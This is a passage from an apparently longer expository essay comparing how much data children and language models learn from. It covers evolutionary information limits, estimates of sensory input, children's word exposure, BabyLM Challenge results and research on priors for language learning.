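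Hledík and colleagues found a likely reason for such failures. Strong selection can maintain about ln 2/μ bits per unit of C, whereas weak selection can maintain up to N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)]. They simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 positions and two alleles at each, where every good allele raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits in the genome, less than a tenth of a bit per position, with a C of only 0.0012. Without recombination, the same amount of selection maintained less. Watkins's *Precision of adaptation* likewise concludes that sexual populations can use their much higher capacity only if the instructions in their genomes are spread over many positions.

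The number of positions under selection is therefore a poor guide to how much information a genome holds, and Hledík and colleagues decline to estimate that amount for any real organism.

### Six hundred million years of selection

These limits are all rates per generation, so the total information added depends on how long a generation lasted. Tiny early ancestors may have bred several times a year, while people take 20 years or more. Worden assumes about 100 million generations in half a billion years, an average of five years each. The table covers generations of five weeks to five years over 600 million years. It compares the one-bit limit, the 600 bits from the human example and MacKay's √G, which is about 77,000 bits for a genome of 6 × 10^9 bits. It gives each total as a multiple of the genome's capacity of 750 megabytes.

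| Generation length | Generations | 1 bit each (asexual) | 600 bits each | 77,000 bits each (sexual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 6 × 10^9 | 1 | 600 | 77,000 |
| 1 year | 6 × 10^8 | 0.1 | 60 | 7,700 |
| 5 years | 1.2 × 10^8 | 0.02 | 12 | 1,500 |

A genome can't hold more than its capacity, so a total above 1 means that selection had time to fill the genome and rewrite it repeatedly. Over such a long period, storage is the only limit that matters under MacKay's assumptions, but under the one-bit limit the speed of selection matters more unless generations were very short. With one generation a year, the one-bit limit gives a total of 75 megabytes, which happens to equal the estimate for DNA under selection. The true rate is unknown. A strict one-bit limit is hard to defend because our ancestors reproduced sexually and many human traits depend on many genes with small effects, though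 epistasis could keep the actual gain far below MacKay's.

Worden's estimate for the brain is lower still. He supposes, for illustration, that the brain gained a tenth of a bit per generation, which gives 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, over the history of animals. That is an eighth of the 10 megabytes estimated from the share of genes especially active in the brain.

The choice of limit matters more for what sets humans apart from other apes. The six million years since the split from chimpanzees amount to about 300,000 generations of 20 years. In that time, selection could have added 37.5 kilobytes at one bit per generation, or more than 22 megabytes at 600 bits. That total has to cover changes throughout the body, from the pelvis to the immune system, as well as the brain. Worden, who considers only the last two million years, concludes that at most a few percent of human brain design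 is new and that language must rely mainly on abilities other primates already had. He equates those two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. 100,000 generations is more realistic, but still gives only 100,000 bits at his rate.

### The computation behind each bit

Dividing the 10^41 FLOP of evolutionary compute by everything the genome could hold gives

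10^41 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP per bit

At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, each bit corresponds to the computation of about 17 million human brains from birth to maturity. This is the lowest average the 10^41 figure allows, since it assumes that every base pair is useful and that none of the genome's information is older than nervous systems. Counting only the 10 megabytes for the brain raises the average to about 10^33 FLOP per bit.

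For comparison, a brain that performs 10^24 FLOP and ends up with one bit in each of 10^14 synapses uses 10^10 FLOP per bit. Some of those bits may not come from learning, but even if only one in a million did, the brain would use an average of 10^16 FLOP per learned bit. Evolution can therefore account for nearly all of the computation behind an adult human while supplying only a small part of the information in the adult's brain.

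Most of the 10^41 FLOP went into keeping animals alive rather than searching for better genomes. A worm's neurons do the same amount of computation whether or not a valuable mutation spreads in its generation. If we count only 10^12 worm-like ancestors, the total falls to 10^32 FLOP and the average to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per bit, which is still far above the figure for a single brain.

### What a few bits can be worth

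Someone who thinks evolution did most of the training can accept all of this and reply that the inherited bits are especially useful. A bit that improves the learning process helps with everything the animal learns, so it can be worth far more than a bit that records one fact. Suppose an animal learns 1,000 skills, each of which would normally take a million examples, and one inherited bit halves that number. The bit saves 500 million examples in a lifetime, and it does so again in every descendant that inherits it.

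A small amount of inherited information could explain the 10,000- to 100,000-fold gap in language data between language models and children, if it specified design choices whose effects multiplied. If each choice halved the data needed, 14 to 17 of them would close the gap. Real improvements are usually smaller. If each saved 10–15%, as the switch from AdamW to Muon did in one set of experiments, closing the gap would take roughly 60 to 110 choices. Even at a hundred bits per choice, that is at most 11,000 bits, well under the 300,000 that the one-bit limit allows since the split from chimpanzees.

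The weak point in this reply is the assumption that the savings multiply. Two changes may correct the same fault, so the second adds little after the first, and there may not be enough good changes to find. Selection also favors a gene that speeds up learning only if faster learning leads to more surviving offspring, and that advantage shrinks once learning is already quick, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

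## How much data the senses deliver in childhood

The 10,000- to 100,000-fold gap between language models and children covers only language. A child also spends every waking hour looking, listening and touching. If that experience counts as training data, the gap could shrink or even reverse, and evolution would have less to explain. The total depends on where one measures along the path from the eye to behaviour. For the first twelve years of life, estimates run from 250 megabytes to 25 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

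### LeCun's petabyte

The best-known estimate is by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, started from the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from each eye to the brain. He assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years, about 11 hours a day:

2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bytes/s × 5.76 × 10^7 s ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

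That is 1.15 petabytes. A language model trained on 10^13 tokens of two bytes each receives 2 × 10^13 bytes, or 20 terabytes. The child's total is 57 times as large, which he rounded to 50. On these assumptions, a baby has received more data than the model after about 280 waking hours, before it is a month old.

In later slides, from September 2025, LeCun (2025) reduced the rate to 1 byte per second per fibre and raised the model's data to 3 × 10^13 tokens of three bytes each. On these figures, the child receives about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes and the model 0.9 × 10^14. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) uses the same figures. In both, he still concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model, but the margin has fallen from 57-fold to less than 30%.

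### What the optic nerve carries

Measurements support the lower rate. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded from guinea pig ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They showed each retina short films of natural scenes, with motion similar to what an animal sees when it turns its eyes or walks, and repeated each film 60 to 100 times. A cell's firing changes during the film, but it also differs somewhat between showings of the same film, and those differences are noise. Subtracting the noise from the total variation leaves the information the cell transmits about the film.

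The average was 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on the type of cell. Allowing for how common each type is, Koch and colleagues estimated that the guinea pig's 100,000 fibres together carry about 875,000 bits per second, or 8.75 bits each. At the same average, the million or so ganglion cells in a human retina would send about 8.75 megabits per second. Koch and colleagues did not print this number, but they wrote that the human retina would transmit data at "roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection", which was originally 10 megabits per second. LeCun's first figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fibre was therefore about nine times too high, while his later figure of 8 bits is close to the measured average.

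A 2026 LessWrong essay on sample efficiency used this measurement to correct the 2024 calculation. It assumes 10 megabits per second for one eye and adds only 20% for the other, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. It also extends the period to age twelve, with 2 × 10^8 waking seconds, or nearly 13 hours a day:

1.2 × 10^7 bits/s × 2 × 10^8 s = 2.4 × 10^15 bits = 300 terabytes

The essay assumes the model is trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens, the largest training set it lists for an open model. At 16 bits per token, this text takes up 80 terabytes of storage, so the child receives about four times as much. But English is highly predictable, so it contains only about one bit of information per character. At four characters per token, the text holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits of information, and the child receives 15 times as much.

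The arithmetic is right, but some inputs are rough. Using 8.75 megabits per second instead of 10 lowers the total to about 260 terabytes and the ratio to 13. The 20% for the second eye is a guess, although any value from 0% to 100% keeps the total between 250 and 500 terabytes. The guinea-pig rate also may not apply to people. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits per second per cell in awake mice, close to the guinea-pig average. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists other measurements, from under 2 bits per second in rabbits shown flashing spots to 21 in guinea pigs. The true rate could therefore be several times lower than the one used here or about twice as high, but LeCun's original 80 bits per second is well outside this range.

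A more serious problem is that the 15-fold ratio uses different measures for text and vision. The figure of one bit per character leaves out what a reader could predict from the preceding text. Koch and colleagues counted each ganglion cell as an independent channel, although they knew that neighbouring cells partly repeat each other. They also looked for patterns in each cell's firing over only about 40 milliseconds, so their method could not account for a scene staying the same for minutes. At the corrected rate, a child who stares at a wall for one minute counts as receiving 720 megabits. A fair comparison would remove this repetition too, which would bring the ratio below 15, possibly far below.

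### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the information rates of the eye's cones and of human behaviour. Cones are the cells that detect light in good conditions. Each can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million in one eye can transmit 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second, which they round to 10^9. They put behaviour at about 10 bits per second.

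They reach this second figure by counting the different actions a person could have chosen in a given time. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and English carries one bit per character, so the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. The record holder in one memory sport studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and then recalled its order. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so this player took in 226 bits at 18 bits per second. Other activities in their survey range from 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that such rates count only choices that affect the task, such as which key a typist hits, and not how hard the typist hits it or whether they blink.

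Zheng and Meister also estimate that one optic nerve carries at most 100 megabits per second. They assume that a million fibres each fire 50 times a second and that each spike (a single firing) carries 2 bits. Their estimate is ten times the rate that Koch and colleagues' measurements imply, and the difference may come mainly from the bits per spike. Cells in the awake mice fired 34 times a second on average, but each spike carried only about 0.3 bits, so each cell sent about 10 bits per second.

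The figures are much lower further along the path. *The restless brain* gives 10^6 bits per second leaving the retina, 10^4 reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives most of the input from the eyes, and 100 or fewer reaching awareness. The table multiplies each rate by the same 2 × 10^8 waking seconds and compares the total with the 1.6 × 10^14 bits of information in the text.

| Where the information is measured | Bits per second | Total by age twelve | Multiple of the text |
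|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 10^9 | 25 petabytes | 1,250 |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 1.6 × 10^8 | 4 petabytes | 200 |
| One optic nerve, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 10^8 | 2.5 petabytes | 125 |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun, 2025) | 1.6 × 10^7 | 400 terabytes | 20 |
| Both optic nerves, allowing for overlap (LessWrong essay) | 1.2 × 10^7 | 300 terabytes | 15 |
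| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10^6 | 25 terabytes | 1.25 |
| Input to the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10^4 | 250 gigabytes | 1/80 |
| Visual awareness, upper limit (*The restless brain*) | 100 | 2.5 gigabytes | 1/8,000 |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 250 megabytes | 1/80,000 |

The highest and lowest totals come from the same paper and differ by eight orders of magnitude. Depending on which is used, a child receives over a thousand times as much information as the language model or 80,000 times less. Only the conflicting optic nerve estimates measure the same quantity, and better recordings could settle that disagreement. The rest of the spread comes from measuring different quantities.

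In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun described his petabyte as the information that reaches a child's visual cortex, but his calculation doesn't measure what arrives there. *The restless brain* gives a rate for the cortex that is 16,000 times lower than the one he used. That rate may be too low, since the same source's figure for the retina works out at about one bit per second per fibre, well below what Koch and colleagues measured.

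### Is ten bits a limit on learning?

Zheng and Meister treat 10 bits per second as a limit on both how much people can learn and how fast they can act. Someone learning at that rate day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. By age twelve the total would be 250 megabytes, a third of what the genome can hold but 25 times the 10 megabytes estimated earlier for the DNA that matters most to the brain. So even the lowest figure in the table suggests that experience supplies more of the brain's information than inheritance does, though by a far smaller margin than a count of synapses implies.

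People also learn from things they never consciously notice, but Zheng and Meister argue that such learning can involve very little information. They cite experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. All the kittens could have learned is that edges lie within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, which is only about 2 bits (log₂(180/40)). The same fact holds everywhere in the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn it separately for each location.

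This is a good argument about stripes, but much of what a child learns by looking is more complex than a single statistic. Children learn what a cup looks like from behind, how a cat moves and which of several hundred faces belongs to an aunt. They also learn to stand and walk, which requires constant adjustment to signals from the muscles and the inner ear. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories, but told The New York Times (2024) that including such unconscious signals would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Zheng and Meister say that they know of no convincing proposal for how unconscious stimuli could store much more information, but this doesn't show that they can't. Ten bits per second is a reasonable estimate of how quickly people make choices, but the idea that it also limits learning is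 a hypothesis.

### What should count as data

Even a perfect measurement of the information passing through the optic nerve would not show how much a child can learn from it. Television static contains more information, in the technical sense, than any film, because no part of the picture can be predicted from any other, yet a viewer learns nothing from it. Koch and colleagues noted that their natural films produced lower information rates than the random flicker used in earlier experiments, because natural scenes are more predictable.

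*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces LeCun's reply to the complaint that video is more redundant than text. He argues that self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts one part of its data from another, needs redundancy. He is right that redundancy makes learning possible. If a ball's position in one frame had no connection with its position in the next, there would be no laws of motion to discover. But the thousandth ball to fall off a table teaches a child very little, although it adds as many bits to the total as the first. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

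Researchers also don't agree on what counts as one "sample" when they measure sample efficiency. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) counts each waking second as one experience, which gives about 47 million in three years. It compares these with the 22.4 trillion bits of text used to train the language model Llama, and calculates that the child has received more data if each experience contains over 474 kilobits. At the corrected rate of 12 megabits per second, the child has received 25 times as much data as Llama. It is equally correct to compare the number of experiences with the number of tokens, and at 16 bits per token Llama's text contains 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives the model about 30,000 times as many samples as the child.

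Converting everything to tokens helps only if there is a rule for the conversion. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts all the sensory data of a childhood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, without showing a calculation. That is about 30 to a few thousand tokens per second over the roughly 3 × 10^8 waking seconds before adulthood. Dividing the optic nerves' 12 megabits per second by 16 bits per token gives 750,000 tokens per second. The difference comes entirely from what counts as a token. The lower estimate might be the better guide to what a child can use, since a second of ordinary life hardly contains 750,000 separate things to notice.

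Attention complicates the count further. People see fine detail only within a few degrees of where they are looking, and Zheng and Meister describe the impression of a uniformly sharp scene as an illusion. At a noisy party, a listener can follow one conversation, and the brain selects that voice before dividing the sounds into words. But a count taken at the ear would include every conversation in the room.

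Children also choose much of what they see. They turn things over, ask questions and try again when something goes wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested that this lets people seek the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a language model is pretrained on text that others have already written. In the game of Twenty Questions, for example, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among about a million, while guessing one at a time takes 500,000 tries on average. Each answer contains at most one bit in either case. A learner who asks good questions can therefore look thousands of times more sample-efficient than one who doesn't, even if both draw the same conclusions from each answer.

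Replay raises the opposite problem, because a learner can use the same experience many times. The brain reactivates patterns from recent experience, and people also go over events deliberately. Some AI systems train on stored or imagined experience. Byrnes, in a comment on the essay, objected to leaving this out of comparisons. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, trained on about 40 million games. Even if it had needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still want to know about the 40 million. He added that people replaying a memory pay little attention to anything else, so their replay replaces sensory data instead of adding to it.

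His argument works for daydreaming but not for sleep, when replay competes with very little sensory input. Another commenter asked whether the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, so that a few years of experience could provide far more training than the same years of real-time experience alone. Byrnes thought this implausible. Until someone measures how much people learn from replay, nobody can convert hours of experience into a number of training examples.

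### Growing up without sight or hearing

People who are blind from birth provide a more direct test of whether the volume of sensory data matters. Patel and Byrnes both argue that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, apart from tasks that depend on the missing sense. If so, the hundreds of terabytes that pass through the optic nerves can't be what makes people intelligent. Byrnes recalled, without checking, that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. He wanted any chart that compares children with language models to include blind and deafblind people, and he thought the data totals for AI models should include the images they train on.

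Neither of them cites research, but some work on blind children supports them. Landau and Gleitman, in *Language and Experience* (1985), studied children who had been blind from birth or soon after and found that they learned to talk much as sighted children do. One girl had learned a good deal about vision without any visual data. She used "look" and "see" sensibly, and although looking, for her, meant exploring an object with her hands, she understood that other people could see things at a distance.

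It is uncertain how much input a blind child loses. The LessWrong essay estimates that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might double the total from vision alone. By that estimate, a blind child loses half the data and still receives about 300 terabytes by age twelve. If Byrnes is right about the 99%, the child receives only about 3 terabytes, a seventh of the information in the text. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts receptors instead of nerve fibres, and its rates for sight, hearing and touch imply that about 97% of the data is visual. It assumes that each of four million touch receptors delivers 8 bits per second, which is an unreliable guess.

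There is strong evidence that children don't need all those visual bits, but weaker evidence that they don't need sensory experience, because the senses overlap. A blind child can learn by touch that a cup is hollow, stays in one piece when it moves and falls when released. A sighted child learns the same facts by looking, but learning them by touch takes far fewer bits. Other people can also describe to the blind child some of what they have seen.

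Zheng and Meister give an example of how little of the visual stream a person may need. Engineers spent decades trying to restore sight with electrodes that send camera images to the retina, yet every patient with such an implant has remained legally blind. A device that names the objects and people in a scene aloud was already practical in 2018. Speech carries only about 13 bits per second, but it can convey the part of the scene the user wants to know about. This works because the user already knows what a door or a staircase is, so the example doesn't show how few bits a baby needs to learn those concepts.

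Deafblind people would be a stricter test, since they lack both of the senses that carry information from a distance. Helen Keller, the most famous case, became a celebrated writer, but her case is less decisive because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. By then she had been awake for about 2.3 × 10^7 seconds, assuming 11 hours a day. At the corrected rate, her eyes had already sent her brain 34 terabytes, 1.7 times the information in the text of 4 × 10^13 tokens. People who are deafblind from birth never receive this early data, but the conditions responsible often affect the brain as well, and their progress depends heavily on skilled teaching, so a poor outcome wouldn't show that the missing data was essential. A good outcome would be more informative, because it would show that touch and the other remaining senses can be enough.

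This evidence does not show whether people inherit knowledge or a good way of learning. A blind child might understand objects because the brain has innate expectations about them, or because a general learning method can find the same regularities in touch as in vision. Both explanations predict that a child can develop normally without most of the usual sensory data.

Losing access to language does much more harm than blindness, which removes millions of bits per second but leaves language largely intact. Language carries only about 13 bits per second, yet missing it early in life can cause lasting difficulties. Sign languages are complete languages, so a deaf child whose parents sign need not be short of input. This counts against Patel's argument that deaf people who rely on signing and reading are just as intelligent as hearing people despite taking in far less language. Many deaf children,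 however, have hearing parents who don't sign, and some of them get very little language in their early years. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi, in *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (2002), found that deaf adults with little early experience of language did poorly in languages they learned later, while those exposed to a spoken or signed language in infancy did well.

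## Children's words and language models

Children need language early, but they don't need much of it. The best counts of the words they hear come from small recorders that children wear in a pocket all day. In one American project, 329 families near Denver made 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children aged two months to four years. Software estimated how many adult words each child could hear, including words addressed to other people but excluding television. The average was about 12,700 a day. At that rate a child hears 4.6 million words a year and 56 million in twelve years.

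Families varied widely, with two standard deviations either side of the average spanning about 4,200 to 21,300 words a day, or 18 to 93 million over twelve years. Other recordings, of children aged two to four, averaged about 18,000 words a day and ranged from 3,177 to 45,478. The number of words seems to matter less than one might expect. In the Denver project, it explained at most 8% of the variation in children's language scores, although a few days of recording are a noisy measure of what a child usually hears.

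Researchers often use 100 million words as a round figure for the language a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that children can acquire language from fewer words, and The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the figure close to what a person encounters in the first 13 years. Reaching 100 million by age twelve takes about 23,000 words a day, more than either average. But the recordings stop before most children can read, so 100 million is a reasonable upper estimate.

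Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* covers all of childhood and includes reading. He assumes 2,000 words an hour, about twice the Denver rate. At 16 waking hours a day, 18 years contain about 105,000 hours, which gives 210 million words. He rounds this to 200 million tokens. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The table divides three training set sizes by three estimates of the words a person hears or reads, counting each word as one token.

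| Words a person meets | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million (Denver rate, to age 12) | 180,000 | 710,000 | 1.8 million |
| 100 million (round figure, to age 12) | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| 200 million (Patel, to adulthood) | 50,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |

Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold. Given his own figure for people, the training set would have to contain nearly 200 trillion tokens. In 2023, Frank put the difference at 10,000 to 100,000 times. Companies have since started training on more text, while the amount children learn from has not fallen. The ratio therefore reflects how much text companies choose to use for models that also have to write software and answer questions about law. To find out how much text a model needs to learn what a child learns, researchers have to train one on the amount of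 language a child receives.

### Whether grammar can be learned from what children hear

Long before language models, linguists argued that children hear too little language to learn grammar from it alone. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who has heard only short sentences might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is". That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule, which depends on how the sentence divides into phrases, is to move the "is" of the main clause, but both rules fit every short sentence the child has heard.

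*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) traces the general argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, to Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. What a child hears is consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complicated rules. Chomsky concluded that statistics gathered from correct sentences could not be enough to learn these rules, and that children must have inborn, language-specific constraints on the grammars they consider, which he called Universal Grammar.

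The main reply is that learners can get more from statistics than Chomsky allowed, because they can also notice what they never hear. Suppose a strict grammar permits only the correct question, while a looser one permits both forms and produces them equally often. Each correct question a child hears then doubles the odds in favour of the strict grammar, without anyone telling the child that the other form is wrong.

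Infants can learn simple statistical patterns in speech. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologist Jenny Saffran and colleagues, eight-month-olds heard two minutes of unbroken nonsense syllables. They could then distinguish sequences whose syllables always occurred together from sequences whose syllables only sometimes did.

This reply works only if children hear enough of the relevant sentences, but the argument usually concerns constructions that are rare in speech to children. The calculation also assumes that the child has already narrowed the possible grammars to those two. Either view therefore requires some prior. The two sides dispute whether it has to be specific to language, or whether a general preference for simple rules and for grouping things into larger units would be enough.

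Language models write grammatical English although nobody builds grammar into them. That seemed to settle the dispute, but it doesn't rebut an argument about how little data children get, because the models learn from far more text than any child does.

### Training on a child's share

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition held every year since 2023, removes that advantage. *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) limited entrants to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, using text that the organizers supplied. *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) kept those limits but let entrants assemble their own text.

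Neither of the first two rounds limited repetition, and in 2024 the models that went over their text more often did better. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, therefore introduced a cap of about ten passes. They considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child and unfair to groups with fewer computers. A model in the larger track, which has a budget of 100 million words, can still process a billion words in total. The 2026 round kept the cap and added a track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

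The organizers' 100 million words only approximate what a child hears. The 2025 set included 29 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) classifies 70% of the second round's text as child-oriented, up from 39% in the first.

The best-known test of the resulting models is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The human baseline comes from twenty adults who judged a sample of the pairs. Bazin and colleagues collected the scores of the leading models.

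| Learner | Words of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a standard design that predicts the next word | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, a winner in 2023 | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024 | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | – | about 90% |

Progress then slowed. In 2025, the organizers retrained GPT-BERT under the new cap and used it as the baseline. Averaged over a wider set of language tasks, the winner of the 10-million-word track scored 58.3, against GPT-BERT's best of 57.3. In the 100-million-word track, the winner scored 58.4, below GPT-BERT's 63.0. GPT-BERT remained the baseline in 2026. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists that year's tests, which also compared models with human reading times and with the ages at which children learn particular words.

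### What helped, and what didn't

The improvements came mostly from changing the model or its training task. GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words from the context on either side. Models trained to fill in hidden words generally score higher on grammar than models trained only to predict the next word. ELC-BERT lets each layer combine the outputs of all earlier layers. The training method for the 2025 winner with 10 million words hides words more often if the model predicts them poorly.

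Imitating a child's circumstances helped less. The most popular approach, presenting easy text before hard text, brought no consistent benefit when people chose the order. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. No competition entry that also trained on pictures beat the organizers' baselines, although Charpentier and colleagues mention a 2025 workshop paper whose models did. Entries that got feedback from a larger "teacher" model never beat those that trained only on text.

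This suggests that the difference between children and models lies more in the learner than in the text. The evidence about pictures is weaker, because only one team entered that track in 2025 and the supplied image data may have held the models back. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, may also be unable to use cues that matter to a child, such as who is speaking.

The remaining gap on ordinary grammar is small. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models limited to 100 million words of training text did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on vastly more text. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 round had learned a wide variety of constructions, including hard ones. A model that only had to recognize common English sentence patterns would not need most of the trillions of tokens used to train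 large models.

The models do much worse on the rare constructions at the centre of Chomsky's argument. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and enlarging the training text to 50 million words didn't help. Other networks, trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children, did not favour the phrase-based question rule over the one based on word order. Bazin and colleagues cite estimates that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. The Denver rate implies about half that many words by that age, so the gap between children and models may be larger than these estimates suggest.

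Models with this little training also can't learn much from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace some of their tests with prompts that showed the model what to do, but the models couldn't learn from such prompts. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism for in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 25 to 50 times the BabyLM limit. A young child can often learn a new word from a few uses of it. In the same BabyLM round, models trained on 100 million words also fell well short of children at grasping what a speaker implies.

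Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, and rightly add that the models' failures don't prove it either. A transformer that can't learn question formation from 50 million words may lack Universal Grammar or some general ability unrelated to grammar. It also lacks everything a child sees and touches while people talk.

### Teaching a network to expect simple grammars

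Researchers can try to give an ordinary model a useful prior before training it on English, instead of searching for a better model. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this with meta-learning in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They began with a program that generates artificial languages, each of which is just a rule for strings of letters, such as "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's". The program builds each rule from a fixed set of parts and produces rules with fewer parts more often.

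The researchers then used 25,000 of these languages to tune the network's starting parameters. For each language, the MAML algorithm adjusted the parameters according to how well a copy of the network predicted new strings after training on that language. The researchers then gave the network 56 languages to learn, some from as few as 10 examples. By their measure, it did about as well as a Bayesian program designed for the task and far better than a network with ordinary starting parameters. It could also learn from real English text, where it outdid a standard network on recursion (placing phrases inside phrases) and priming (the tendency to expect a sentence structure that has just occurred).

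*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that this gave the network a prior. It argues that a prior has to influence all of learning by weighing every hypothesis against the data, whereas the network only received a good starting point and nothing kept it there. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after at most 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for 55, the network increasingly memorized its examples and got worse at predicting new strings, in all 56 languages.

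They also object to the measure of success, which covered only the 25 most frequent strings. In the language of matching a's and b's, a network trained on 1,000 examples got a perfect score, but it could tell where a string should end only if the string had no more than 38 a's. The Bayesian program had learned the rule and could handle any number.

The objection about memorizing is serious, but the dispute over the word "prior" matters less for comparisons with people, because a brain could inherit a good starting point for learning without inheriting a set of probabilities. Midler and Pan Vazquez also evolved starting parameters that make later learning faster. In the critics' own data, the network impressively ended strings correctly up to 51 a's after only ten examples, none with more than four. It had not learned to count perfectly, but training on thousands of related languages had let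 it generalize far beyond those examples.

### Practice without any language

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used training data that contains no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each showing one of a few symbols. At every step, the same rule sets each cell's new symbol according to its neighbours. Here the rule is a small neural network with random parameters, and each sequence uses a different network. The researchers removed sequences that were too regular to be useful. To predict what comes next in a sequence, a model has to work out the rule from the part it has already seen.

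Models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters were trained first on 164 million tokens of such patterns and then on ordinary text. They predicted text up to 6% better than models that skipped the first stage, and reached the same performance about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with the patterns also helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Resetting the parameters that control which earlier tokens a model draws on removed most of the benefit, which suggests that the models had learned a way of using context.

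In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of these experiments in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* and obtained a 5.4% improvement. They then changed a single number, the spread of the random values that represent each token at the start of training. This improved the model that had not practised on cellular automata by 9%, and practising on them no longer helped. Much of the original benefit had come from compensating for a poor initial setting. The setting takes only a few bits to specify, so this is another example of a large gain from very little information.

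Stern and colleagues also tested practice on strings of nested brackets, such as "({}())", in which every bracket that opens has to close. With the best initial settings, both kinds of practice still helped models that then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about the scale of a child's experience, but not models that trained on a billion.

When the practice had to share a fixed amount of computation with ordinary training, it never helped, and further passes over the same 100 million tokens of text worked better. That result matters to an engineer with limited computation, but it matters less for the comparison with children, because a child does not have to perform the computation that produced its inheritance.

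### The gains beside the gap

A model that learns 1.6 times as fast still needs tens of thousands of times as much text as a person. If every improvement sped up learning by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 and none overlapped, closing a gap of 50,000 to 500,000 times would take 23 to 39 of them. But they do overlap. The better initial setting and the cellular automata each helped a badly initialized model, but together they did no better than the setting alone. Even the 5.17-fold reduction in data that Kim and colleagues estimated for better training methods would leave a gap of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times.

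That comparison may understate the strength of the priors, because only part of the gap is in learning grammar. Trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT scores within a few points of an adult on common constructions. A prior for language would mainly have to account for learning rare constructions and for learning new things from a few examples, and nobody has measured how much less data either would need with the right prior. McCoy and Griffiths showed large reductions in the data needed to learn artificial languages, but those languages were built from the same parts as the ones their network had trained on.

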